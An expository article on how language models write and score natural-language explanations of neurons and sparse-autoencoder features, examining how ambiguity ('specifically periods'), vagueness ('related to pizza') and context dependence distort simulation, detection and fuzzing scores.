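# Limits of natural-language explanations of neurons: vagueness, ambiguity and context dependence

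## How language models write and test explanations of neurons

A natural-language explanation of a neuron is a short phrase, usually in English, that describes what kind of text makes that small part of a language model respond. Language models are neural networks, whose inner workings are very long lists of unlabeled numbers. People used to inspect the parts by hand, but since 2023 researchers have given much of that work to other language models, which can write hundreds of thousands of explanations. This work is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in the field hope, among other things, to find problems such as dishonesty by looking inside a model.

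GPT-4 wrote one such explanation, "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", for a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model also made by OpenAI. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, quote it as an example of a phrase that is hard to interpret precisely. The neuron should surely respond to "1987". It should respond to "2013" if "2000s" means the century, but perhaps not if it means the decade. "1994" falls under "mostly", which allows some other years but doesn't specify how many or how strongly the neuron should respond to them. A reader skimming a list of such phrases may not notice these ambiguities, but they have to be resolved before anyone can test the explanation against the neuron.

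### Neurons and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and represents each token as a list of numbers that successive layers revise. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer contains a feed-forward network, and a neuron is one unit inside that network. It multiplies the incoming list $h$, entry by entry, by its own list of learned weights $w$, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function:

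$$a = \mathrm{act}(h \cdot w)$$

The result, one number per token, is the neuron's activation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), counts a neuron as having fired when this number is positive. Other parts of the network have already mixed information from the preceding text into $h$, so the same word can produce different activations in different sentences.

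Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, instead of its own neuron. A short description of a polysemantic neuron will leave something out, however carefully it is worded.

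Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, recorded the internal state $x$ of small language models over a large body of text. They then trained a second network to rebuild each state from as few ingredients as possible:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

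ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each direction $f_i$ is a feature, and its activation $c_i$ is the amount of it that goes into the rebuilt state $\hat{x}$. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of many features at once. Because features have activations, as neurons do, a method for explaining neurons works on features with little change.

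Features tend to respond to a narrower range of inputs than neurons do, but they can still be hard to describe precisely. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds to apostrophes, while the single dimension of the model's state that came closest to representing apostrophes also responded to much else. The feature didn't respond to some apostrophes, and other features covered those in "we'll" and "don't", so the explanation "apostrophes" would be clear but too broad.

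### Explain, simulate, score

Most later work builds on the method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published at OpenAI in May 2023. The method uses GPT-4 first as an explainer, which writes a phrase describing the neuron, and then as a simulator, which tries to predict the neuron's activations from that phrase.

The team ran GPT-2 XL over 50,000 passages and picked out, for each neuron, the 20 that activated it most, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, recount in their course notes. Passages with strong activations gave better explanations than random ones. The explainer receives some of these passages as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a short phrase. The simulator then receives the phrase and a set of passages without activations,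 and predicts a value for every token. The last step compares the predictions $s_i$ with the real activations $a_i$ by computing their correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are the averages. This number is the simulation score. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, about 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when the predictions tend to fall as the activations rise. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so it measures how well the predictions match the pattern of a neuron's responses, not their absolute size.

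For example, we can test the explanation about years on an invented fragment of five tokens, where the neuron responds strongly to "1987" and somewhat less to "1994". Given the word "mostly" in the explanation, one simulator predicts almost no activation for years outside the named decades, and another predicts half as much as for years within them.

| | from | 1987 | to | 1994 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
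| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Prediction, strict reading | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction, loose reading | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under the strict reading, the numerator is 60 and the denominator is $\sqrt{80 \times 72} \approx 75.9$, so the score is 0.79. Under the loose reading, the numerator is 75 and the denominator is the same, so the score is 0.99. The neuron, the text and the phrase are identical in both cases, so the scores differ only because one adverb is read differently.

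A real score uses only somewhat more text than this. Cunningham and colleagues, who followed the method closely, showed GPT-4 five passages of 64 tokens and scored its explanation on ten others, five with strong activations and five random, for 640 tokens in all. They used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because scoring requires the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers, and OpenAI's public interface did not return those for GPT-4. They included passages with strong activations because most features are inactive most of the time, so ten random passages would probably contain no strong activation to predict. This mixture also raises the scores, which were considerably lower on random passages alone.

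GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the project that "the vast majority" scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the phrase accounts for most of what the neuron does on the text that activates it most. Most of those neurons were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 at that level, or 0.6 percent of all the neurons. They tested 300 of them separately and found that predictions based on the phrases were often wrong about when the neuron would fire. Scores were also lower in deeper layers. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10, even on the favourable mixture of passages.

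A poor score has several possible causes. The neuron may be polysemantic, the explainer may have missed the pattern, the simulator may have misapplied a good phrase, or the phrase may have more than one reading. One experiment in the original project helps separate these causes. The team searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, rather than using individual neurons, and adjusted each direction to raise its score. The average score rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Some of that gain is unsurprising because the search optimized the score directly, but the explanations were still short English phrases, so much of the original failure must come from the neurons.

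OpenAI warned in its summary that short English explanations might not be enough, because a neuron's behaviour may be too complicated to describe briefly, or the neuron may represent a concept that people do not understand or have no word for. Both reasons concern what a short phrase can cover, whereas the problem with "mostly" remains even when the phrase is roughly right.

### Detection and fuzzing

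Simulation is slow because the simulator must produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed faster tests that treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts text by whether it activates the feature. They reasoned that whether a feature fires matters more than how strongly, because a typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01 percent of contexts.

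In detection, a language model receives the explanation and a whole passage and judges whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether the right ones are marked. For example, given the explanation about years and the sentence "The band formed in 1987 and sold 2,000 records", the model can pass detection just by noticing that the sentence contains a suitable year. Fuzzing is stricter, because the model should answer no if "2,000" is marked.

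Paulo and colleagues describe detection as the more forgiving test, since the judge doesn't have to locate the activation. Fuzzing agrees most closely with the simulation score. Using both tests can reveal when an explanation names the right tokens but misses the contexts in which they activate the neuron, because it will do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection. Both tests require a yes-or-no answer, so a judge unsure about "1994" must include or exclude it, whereas a simulator can answer 5 out of 10. Researchers can capture that uncertainty by also recording how confident the judge was.

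An explanation can also be too narrow or too broad because of how the explainer's examples were chosen, rather than because of the limits of English. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest activations tend to be concise and specific but miss the weaker cases, while those written from examples spread evenly over the whole range can be too broad to mean much.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and context dependence

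Linguists classify the faults that come from English itself as vagueness, ambiguity or context dependence. *Vagueness and context dependence*, a course handout by the Stanford linguist Potts (2025), distinguishes the three with everyday examples.

An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, with no meaning in between. "Chris saw a crane, and Kathryn did too" can mean that both saw birds or that both saw machines, but not that one saw a bird and the other a machine.

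A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Noonish" is an example. 12:01 is noonish, and if every noonish time is still noonish a minute later, then 11:59 at night is noonish too. That conclusion is absurd, but no minute is the obvious cutoff.

An expression is context-dependent if its meaning varies with the situation. The linguist Barbara Partee gave the example of a really tall snowman in a 1995 chapter on word meaning. How tall the snowman must be to count as "really tall" depends on whether a two-year-old or a college fraternity built it.

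Vagueness in this sense differs from generality, though everyday speech uses "vague" for both. Potts points out that "some numbers are prime" is extremely general but not vague at all. The distinction matters for neurons because an explanation can be too broad and still have a precise meaning. Bills and colleagues credit their co-author Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were "overly broad". When an explanation is precise but too broad, the mistake lies in the explainer's choice of phrase rather than in the vagueness of English.

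Partee argued against the "common prejudice that vagueness is always a bad thing". Vague and ambiguous words are flexible, as Huang and colleagues summarise her view, and context lets people agree on a specific meaning when they need one, so a fairly small vocabulary can cover a complicated world. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, give a mathematical version of the argument for ambiguity. They measure a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning $M$ by its entropy, in bits:

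$$H[M] = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

If "crane" is equally likely to mean the bird or the machine, the uncertainty is one bit. On a building site it is close to zero. Whenever the context $C$ carries information about the meaning $M$, the uncertainty without context, $H[M]$, is greater than $H[M \mid C]$, the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context. An efficient language supplies only the information needed to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Spelling out "crane, the machine" to a builder would waste effort, because the builder already knows which is meant. The words of an efficient language will therefore look ambiguous to anyone who meets them out of context.

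The proof assumes that speaker and listener share much the same code and are equally able to use the context. Explanations of neurons fit that assumption poorly, because the explainer has the activating passages in its prompt and the simulator gets the phrase without them. People can ask a speaker to clarify an unclear phrase, but Huang and colleagues note that the explanation methods of 2023 did not allow this.

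### Use in 2025 and 2026

The method has spread despite these problems. Feldhus and Kopf list ten studies that use the simulation score in some form. The results can be browsed on Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page documents a version of OpenAI's procedure that Johnny Lin adapted to newer models. A sample explanation there reads "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses", which does not specify whether large businesses count.

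Researchers also use the scores to compare sparse autoencoders. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes this as common practice and shows that cues in the stored test data can reveal many of the answers without the explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on multilingual features. Average precision, the share of predicted activations that occurred, was 0.85. Recall, the share of actual activations that the explanations predicted, was only 0.64, because the explainer worked from the strongest examples, which often came from one or a few languages.

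In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two open models, Qwen and Mistral, each write one-sentence descriptions and test the other's. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an AI agent investigates features of Google's Gemma-2-2b over repeated rounds, forming hypotheses about both the text that activates a feature and the output the feature promotes.

Some tools that classify documents now also use English descriptions of features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a detector for machine-written text that screens features by simulation score, which measures how well a feature's description predicts its activations. A simple statistical model then classifies each document from the features that remain. To explain a verdict, the detector lists the features that contributed most to it, each with its English description.

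## Ambiguity: "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods"

GPT-4 explained one neuron in GPT-2 XL as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues point out that the phrase names a general concept and then a subset of it, so a reader can't tell whether the explanation covers the rest of the concept. Other explanations follow the same pattern, such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai".

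### Three readings

A reader could take "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" in three ways. On the narrow reading, the neuron responds only to periods. On the wide reading, it responds to all sentence-ending punctuation, and periods are just an example. On the graded reading, it responds to all sentence-ending punctuation but most strongly to periods.

To test a reading, we have to write it as a prediction. Huang and colleagues treat the meaning of an explanation as a set of strings, its denotation, and predict that the neuron's activation will be above zero on those strings and no others. Let $S$ be the set of sentence-ending marks, $P$ the periods among them, and $a(q)$ the activation on a token $q$. The readings then become:

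$$\text{narrow: } a(q) > 0 \text{ exactly when } q \in P$$

$$\text{wide: } a(q) > 0 \text{ exactly when } q \in S$$

$$\text{graded: } \bar{a}(P) > \bar{a}(S \setminus P) > \bar{a}(\text{other tokens})$$

A bar marks an average, and $S \setminus P$ contains the question marks and exclamation marks.

An invented test set contains 60 periods, 25 question marks, 15 exclamation marks and 100 other tokens. The neuron fires on all 60 periods and 5 of the question marks, so it fires 65 times. The table shows the precision, recall and F1 of each reading. F1 is the harmonic mean $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ and $R$ now stand for precision and recall.

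| Reading | Predicted activations | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Wide | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Graded | none until someone sets a threshold | – | – | – | – |

The two readings lead to different scores and opposite corrections. On the narrow reading, the explanation misses five question marks, so a researcher would broaden it slightly. On the wide reading, it produces 35 false alarms, so a researcher would make it much narrower.

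Suppose another neuron with the same explanation fires on all 100 sentence-ending marks. The narrow reading scores 0.75 and the wide reading scores 1.00. Someone who picks the higher-scoring reading for each neuron will give the explanation 0.96 for the first and 1.00 for the second, although the two neurons respond very differently to question marks. This is a good reason to choose a reading before looking at the activations.

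The graded reading is harder to test. It predicts an order, which the first neuron follows, but a neuron that fired on all the periods and 39 of the 40 other marks would follow it too. Precision and recall require a yes or no for each token, so someone has to set a threshold for how strong a response must be to count. A low threshold turns the graded reading into the wide one, and a high threshold can turn it into the narrow one.

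Simulation avoids the threshold, but the simulator then has to choose numbers that the explanation doesn't give. Suppose the first neuron fires equally strongly all 65 times and the simulator predicts 10 for every period. Predicting either 2 or 8 for each of the other sentence-ending marks would be a fair reading of "most strongly to periods". The simulation score is 0.95 if it predicts 2 and 0.78 if it predicts 8.

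### Why "specifically" suggests "only"

Many readers will lean towards the narrow reading, even though the phrase doesn't contain the word "only". The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term implicature for what a speaker conveys by saying something else. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry is "Some athletes smoke", which usually conveys that not all athletes do. If the speaker knew that they all smoked, saying "all" would have been more informative, so the listener infers that the stronger claim is false.

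*Some reflections on scalar strength* (Horn, 2021) distinguishes "horizontal" scales such as "some, many, most, all" from "vertical" ones that run from general to specific, such as "animal, mammal, dog, spaniel". On a vertical scale the specific term is normally stronger, since every spaniel is a dog but not every dog is a spaniel. An explanation of a neuron reverses this order because it makes a claim about every member of a kind. A neuron that responds to all sentence-ending punctuation must respond to all sentence-ending periods, but a neuron that responds to all sentence-ending periods may respond to nothing else. GPT-4 could have made the stronger claim by stopping after "punctuation". Because it added "specifically periods", the reader infers that the neuron does not respond to question marks.

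A speaker can cancel this kind of inference. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. Similarly, "specifically periods, though it responds to question marks too" is a little awkward but makes sense, whereas "only periods, though it responds to question marks too" contradicts itself.

Context can cancel the inference without any extra words. The explainer usually works from the passages that activate the neuron most, and those might happen to contain only periods. A reader who knows this may take "specifically periods" to describe only the passages GPT-4 was given, with no claim about question marks either way. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer "Some athletes smoke" to the question "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" conveys that the speaker doesn't know. But the simulator isn't given the explainer's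 passages, so it can't use them to cancel the inference.

"Only" may sometimes be part of what "specifically" means, rather than something the reader infers. *A University Grammar of English*, a reference grammar, lists expressions that join a general term to a more specific one. "Namely" introduces what the speaker has in mind, "for example" introduces an instance, and "particularly" picks out a part for emphasis. These correspond quite closely to the narrow, wide and graded readings. "Specifically" is not on the list, and people use it in more than one of these ways. If it can mean "namely", the phrase is ambiguous in the same way as "crane"; otherwise, the phrase has one meaning and an optional inference. In either case, a simulator has to decide what to predict for the question marks.

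### "Particularly", "mostly" and "between"

"Particularly" makes the narrow reading less likely. The grammar's example, "The children liked the animals, particularly the monkeys", implies that the children also liked some of the other animals. The neuron for "geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" should therefore respond to at least some other places, though the phrase doesn't specify how much less strongly. This isn't certain, because a dictionary entry on Writing Point, a blog at Charles University in Prague, gives "to a higher degree than is usual" as one sense of "particularly" and glosses another as "specifically".

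"Mostly" causes a different problem because it describes a proportion of activations, which can be high for periods even if the neuron doesn't prefer them. In the invented test set, 60 of the first neuron's 65 activations are on periods, so "sentence-ending punctuation, mostly periods" is true of it. The phrase is also true of the neuron that fires on every sentence-ending mark, because periods are the most common mark in the test set and account for 60 of that neuron's 100 activations. "Particularly periods" would be true of the first neuron, which fires on every period but only a fifth of the question marks, and false of the second. An explainer that sees a list of activating passages can easily mistake a common word for a preferred one, and "mostly" could describe either.

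Ranges can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "years between 2000 and 2003" and note that English speakers vary in whether "between" includes the endpoints. "Pick a number between 1 and 10" normally allows 1 and 10, but the towns between Paris and Lyon do not include Paris. Huang and colleagues commented that "the explanations often need their own explanations" and decided to include both endpoints.

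Whether the endpoints are included matters a lot in a range this short. If the neuron fires on all four years and the test contains each year once, the reading without endpoints predicts firing only on 2001 and 2002. Its precision is 1.00, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. For "between 1900 and 2000", the same choice would affect only two of 101 years.

### Letters or meanings

The readings of "specifically periods" at least agree about periods. Some explanations have readings that agree about almost nothing. Huang and colleagues quote "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", which might refer to words that begin with those two letters or to words with an English negative prefix, such as "un", "in" or "non". "Ancient" fits only the first description and "unhappy" fits only the second. A few words, such as "anaerobic", fit both. (The words "related to" cause trouble of their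 own, but that trouble is vagueness.)

A tester who chooses the wrong reading here will completely reject a good explanation. The choice also affects how to run the test. When Huang and colleagues built test sentences for their sample of 300 explanations, GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on properties such as spelling, because it has no direct access to the characters in a token. They used a small program to check those cases instead. Explanations about form had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. This could be because form is easier to describe exactly, or because neurons that respond to form are simpler.

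Many explanations from a recent method raise the same question. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's direction to a language model's internal state and trains the model's later layers to put that direction into words. The model writes the explanation without any activating text. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation, which came from activating text, was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method's was "forever".

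These explanations make different predictions for "eternal youth" and "a lasting peace". In the passages that activated the feature most, the token with the strongest activation was consistently "forever", whatever the subject. The paper also contrasts "describing bad or unpleasant things" with "nasty", and "introduces contingencies" with "sometimes". In each case, the older explanation describes a meaning, but the evidence supports a specific word. However, the researchers selected these cases, and the strongest passages cannot rule out a weaker response to "eternal".

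The label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" is faulty mainly because the explainer generalised from one word to an idea. "Forever" fits the evidence better but is more ambiguous, since it could refer to the word or to the idea of endless time. Writing "the word 'forever'" would make the first meaning clear. But *A University Grammar of English* notes that people often leave out "the word", as in "'If' is a conjunction", and a label without quotation marks doesn't show which meaning is intended. A tester can settle the matter by trying synonyms such as "eternally", which should also activate the feature if it responds to the idea.

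"Prefix" is ambiguous in the same way. For another feature, the new method produced the explanation "gu- prefix", and the feature responds to "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". The letters "gu" have no shared meaning in these words, so "prefix" can only mean their first letters. This is some reason to read "the prefix 'an'" as just the two letters, although a different model produced that explanation.

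Meng and colleagues scored their method by asking a language model whether each new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's. Explanations from the best version agreed for 52 to 81 percent of features, depending on the test set. The model was told to answer yes if one concept was a subset or superset of the other, so "periods" and "sentence-ending punctuation" would count as a match. This is a reasonable way to check that two explanations are about the same subject, but it doesn't distinguish a narrow explanation from a wide one, or an explanation about a word from one about its meaning.

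### Would a longer sentence solve the problem?

An obvious reply is that all these explanations are just badly written. "Periods, but not question marks or exclamation marks" excludes the wide reading. "From 2000 to 2003 inclusive" makes the endpoints clear, and "words that begin with the letters a-n" makes the prefix clear. Bills and colleagues chose to focus on short explanations, but English also allows longer, more precise ones.

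The reply is right about each of these examples, but extra words can also mislead. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one similar phrase that would not. One feature responds to variants of "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction". A participant took this comment as a condition and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as the phrase that would not activate the feature, but it did so strongly. Another participant saw a description that explicitly mentioned the "p.m." format, but thought it covered any time in the evening.

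The extra words about anticipation are ambiguous in the same way as "specifically periods", because they could either restrict the explanation or merely comment on it. Longer descriptions give readers more chances to get this wrong, and one common method produced descriptions with a median length of 139 characters, against 55 for another. However, English did clearly better than a terse formal notation on two of the 12 features, in one case because the extra words prompted people to write longer phrases.

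A more serious difficulty is that the explainer may not have enough evidence to write a precise explanation. An explainer given only passages with periods would be guessing if it wrote "periods, but not question marks." It would also need passages that show whether question marks activate the neuron.

The usual scores also don't consistently reward precision. Boggust and colleagues explain that, for some metrics, a model writes new text from the description, and the score depends on whether that text activates the feature. A slightly too narrow description does well on these metrics because the text will still activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing favour a slightly too broad description because it will cover all the known activating examples. A phrase such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could do well on both kinds of metric, since a model can write periods for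 the first and accept question marks for the second.

Huang and colleagues consider a stricter kind of English, with fewer of these ambiguities, that explainers could learn to write. They object that readers would need special training, and that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. This objection seems too strong for the pattern with "specifically", because an explainer could instead write "only", "for example" or "most strongly", which readers understand without training. But a rule requiring such wording would fix only the ambiguities that someone has already noticed. For example, "only periods" doesn't settle whether the neuron should respond to the periods in "Dr." and "3.14".

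## Vagueness: "mentions of pizza and related food items"

GPT-4 explained another neuron in GPT-2 XL as "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues ask whether this refers to all Italian food, to the ingredients of pizza, or to both. Even if we knew it meant ingredients, we would still have to decide whether flour counts, since it is also used in bread and cake. This remaining doubt is vagueness, because "related" has borderline cases whichever kind of relation we choose.

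### How common "related to" is

Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30 percent of the 2023 explanations, or over 90,000 of them.

Newer explainers still use the word "related". *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain features of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 from each feature's direction. Nine of its 17 sample explanations contain "related to", including "words and phrases related to taming or domesticating". Another, "mentions of Wi-Fi and related wireless-network configuration terms", has the same form as the pizza explanation. It adds examples such as "ssid" and "WPA", but the list ends in "etc.", so it's still unclear which other terms count.

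The phrase does little harm in some of these explanations. "PHP code related to password hashing" has borderline cases, but an ordinary body of text will contain very few of them. Borderline cases of "mentions of pizza and related food items" are more common, because food is a much more common subject and many foods are somewhat like pizza.

The training method may help explain why the phrase survives. The models first learned to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia, then wrote six candidate explanations for each new feature. A second language model wrote four short texts from each candidate, and the highest activation from any of those texts was the candidate's score. Training on these scores made the explanations more specific. For one feature, "references to naval ships and their specifications" became a longer description that mentions shipbuilding, commissioning and the Royal Navy,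 and the share of new test sentences that strongly activated the feature rose from 0 to 1. But a model asked to write about "pizza and related food items" will probably write about pizza, so the score hardly depends on which foods count as "related".

One of the paper's tests avoids borderline cases. It compares sentences that should activate the feature with sentences that should not, and the prompt specifies that the second group be "completely unrelated" to the explanation. A test with human annotators used harder cases. Each annotator read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, then had to pick the text that activated the feature. They averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50 with the new explanations and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones, compared with 25 expected from guessing. More specific wording probably helped with close cases, although some of Neuronpedia's explanations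 were simply wrong.

### Why "related" has no boundary

Mozzarella is related to pizza as an ingredient, lasagne as another Italian dish, and a burger as something else people order on a Friday night. Each of these relations comes in degrees. For ingredients, we could measure the degree by how many pizzas in every thousand contain them. With invented figures, the argument about "noonish" works for pizza too:

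1. Mozzarella, an ingredient of 900 pizzas in every thousand, is related to pizza.
2. If an ingredient of $n$ pizzas in every thousand is related to pizza, so is an ingredient of $n-1$.
3. Therefore custard, an ingredient of none, is related to pizza.

The second premise seems right at every step, because nobody would draw the line between 412 pizzas and 411. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because the original version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time. Most readers would accept mushrooms, hesitate somewhere around egg or banana, and reject custard, but they would not all hesitate at the same place.

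### What the boundary does to the score

Suppose a test set contains ten mentions each of pizza, its ingredients, other Italian dishes and other fast food. The neuron fires on 10, 6, 1 and 0 of these respectively, or 17 in all. The table shows the effect of reading the explanation more broadly, adding one group at a time.

| Foods that count | Predicted activations | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
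|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza only | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| And ingredients | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| And other Italian dishes | 30 | 17 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| And other fast food | 40 | 17 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The same explanation of the same neuron has an F1 score between 0.60 and 0.86, depending on how closely related to pizza a food must be to count, which the explanation doesn't specify. The score also depends on the kind of relation. F1 is 0.59 if "related" means other Italian dishes but not ingredients, and 0.54 if it means only other fast food.

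Picking the best score afterwards is no fairer here than it was for "specifically periods". It would also reward vagueness, because a vaguer phrase allows more boundaries, which makes it more likely that one of them fits.

In practice, a language model usually decides which foods count as related to pizza, and another model might decide differently. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models judged what an automated verifier could check. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.99 on clear cases, but they confidently contradicted each other on borderline ones. Each model also had its own bias, so the disagreement wasn't just random noise. The models were told not to hedge, and a yes-or-no test such as detection doesn't allow hedging either. If judges of explanations behave similarly, the score for "pizza and related food items" will depend partly on which model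 does the judging.

### Three theories of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what happens in borderline cases, and their theories lead to different ways of scoring the pizza explanation.

On the epistemic theory, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends, a vague word has a sharp boundary that we don't know. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) summarises it as the view that vagueness comes from a lack of knowledge, not from indeterminacy in the world. The second premise of the sorites is then false for some number $n$, though we can't tell which. The pizza explanation therefore makes a definite prediction about every food and has one true F1, but we can report only a range.

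People's use of "related" probably doesn't fix a boundary between 412 pizzas and 411. A neuron's explanation is even less likely to fix one, because GPT-4 wrote it from a handful of passages that may not have included any borderline foods.

Under supervaluationism, which Kit Fine proposed in 1975, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose that pizza always counts, other fast food never does, and ingredients and other Italian dishes count on only some of these ways. Then only the 20 clear cases have a right answer, so only those should enter the score. The neuron fires on all ten mentions of pizza and none of the fast food, which gives an F1 of 1.00.

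That score leaves out seven of the neuron's 17 activations. A neuron would also score 1.00 if it fired on every borderline food or on none of them. Huang and colleagues similarly removed ambiguous sentences from their tests. Leaving out unclear cases is a fair way to avoid penalising a neuron for unclear English, but the score then doesn't show how much of the neuron's behaviour the explanation leaves undecided.

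We can instead apply Fine's idea to the score. If the first three rows of the table are the only reasonable boundaries, "F1 is at least 0.7" is true because it holds for all of them, while "F1 is at least 0.8" is neither true nor false because it holds for only some. This keeps the borderline foods in the test and shows which conclusions depend on how we classify them.

The limits of the borderline region are also vague. Someone might reasonably object that burgers are related to pizza, which would bring back the fourth row. *Vagueness and the Connectives* (2024) presents a formal model of a sorites series in which a definite yes is never right next to a definite no. A number $\delta$ sets how far apart they must be, and the paper acknowledges that the right choice of $\delta$ is also vague.

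A third approach allows degrees of truth. *Predicate and Set Bundles in Multi-valued Logic* (2026) answers the heap paradox by making "this is a heap" less true as grains disappear. In the pizza example, the description likewise becomes slightly less true with each step from mozzarella towards custard. The second premise is therefore nearly right at each step, but the small errors add up to a large one over 900 steps.

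We can read degrees of truth as predicted activation strengths and compute a simulation score from them. Suppose pizza has degree 1, ingredients 0.7, other Italian dishes 0.4 and other fast food 0.1, and we count each real activation as 1 and its absence as 0. The correlation between the degrees and the activations is 0.79. If we swap the degrees of ingredients and other Italian dishes, it falls to 0.57. We no longer need a boundary, but we do need an order, which depends on what kind of relation "related" means.

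### Do activations follow degrees of relatedness?

A good defence of vague explanations is that activations are graded, so a graded word may describe them better than a sharp one. If a neuron responds strongly to pizza, moderately to mozzarella and weakly to lasagne, then "pizza and related food items" is arguably more accurate than any list of foods with a cutoff. The defence works only if foods that people consider less related to pizza generally activate the neuron less.

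*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses how a simple network learns categories, and finds that it arranges objects along internal axes. By the paper's definition, the most typical members of a category sit at the extreme of an axis, so a unit that measured position along that axis would respond most strongly to them.

Real networks offer suggestive cases. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations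 for each of four features, including this one, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the feature cleanly identified. Ratings were high for strong activations and fell as the activations weakened.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they were easy to interpret. They suggest several reasons for the pattern. A feature may respond most strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas, as the defence requires. But a weak activation could instead reflect uncertainty about whether the concept is present. In a story set in San Francisco, "the bridge" might activate a Golden Gate Bridge feature only weakly because it could refer to another bridge, even if it does refer to the Golden Gate. Weak activations on less relevant text could also come from interference from other features, or the explanation could be slightly wrong.

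The ratings also fall further than the defence would predict. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, points out that the text at the feature's median activation is rated "irrelevant", so even a loose reading of "related" doesn't cover it. The post's author estimates from the published graph that "related to the Golden Gate Bridge" accurately describes fewer than 10 percent of the activations.

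One commenter argues that we should weight activations by strength, since weak ones affect the model's output less. Templeton and colleagues also care less about very weak activations, and note that rounding them down to zero can make features more specific with little loss. Weighting by strength is reasonable, but it weakens the defence of vague words. If only the strongest activations matter, and nearly all of those are on references to the bridge, we can drop "related to" from the explanation.

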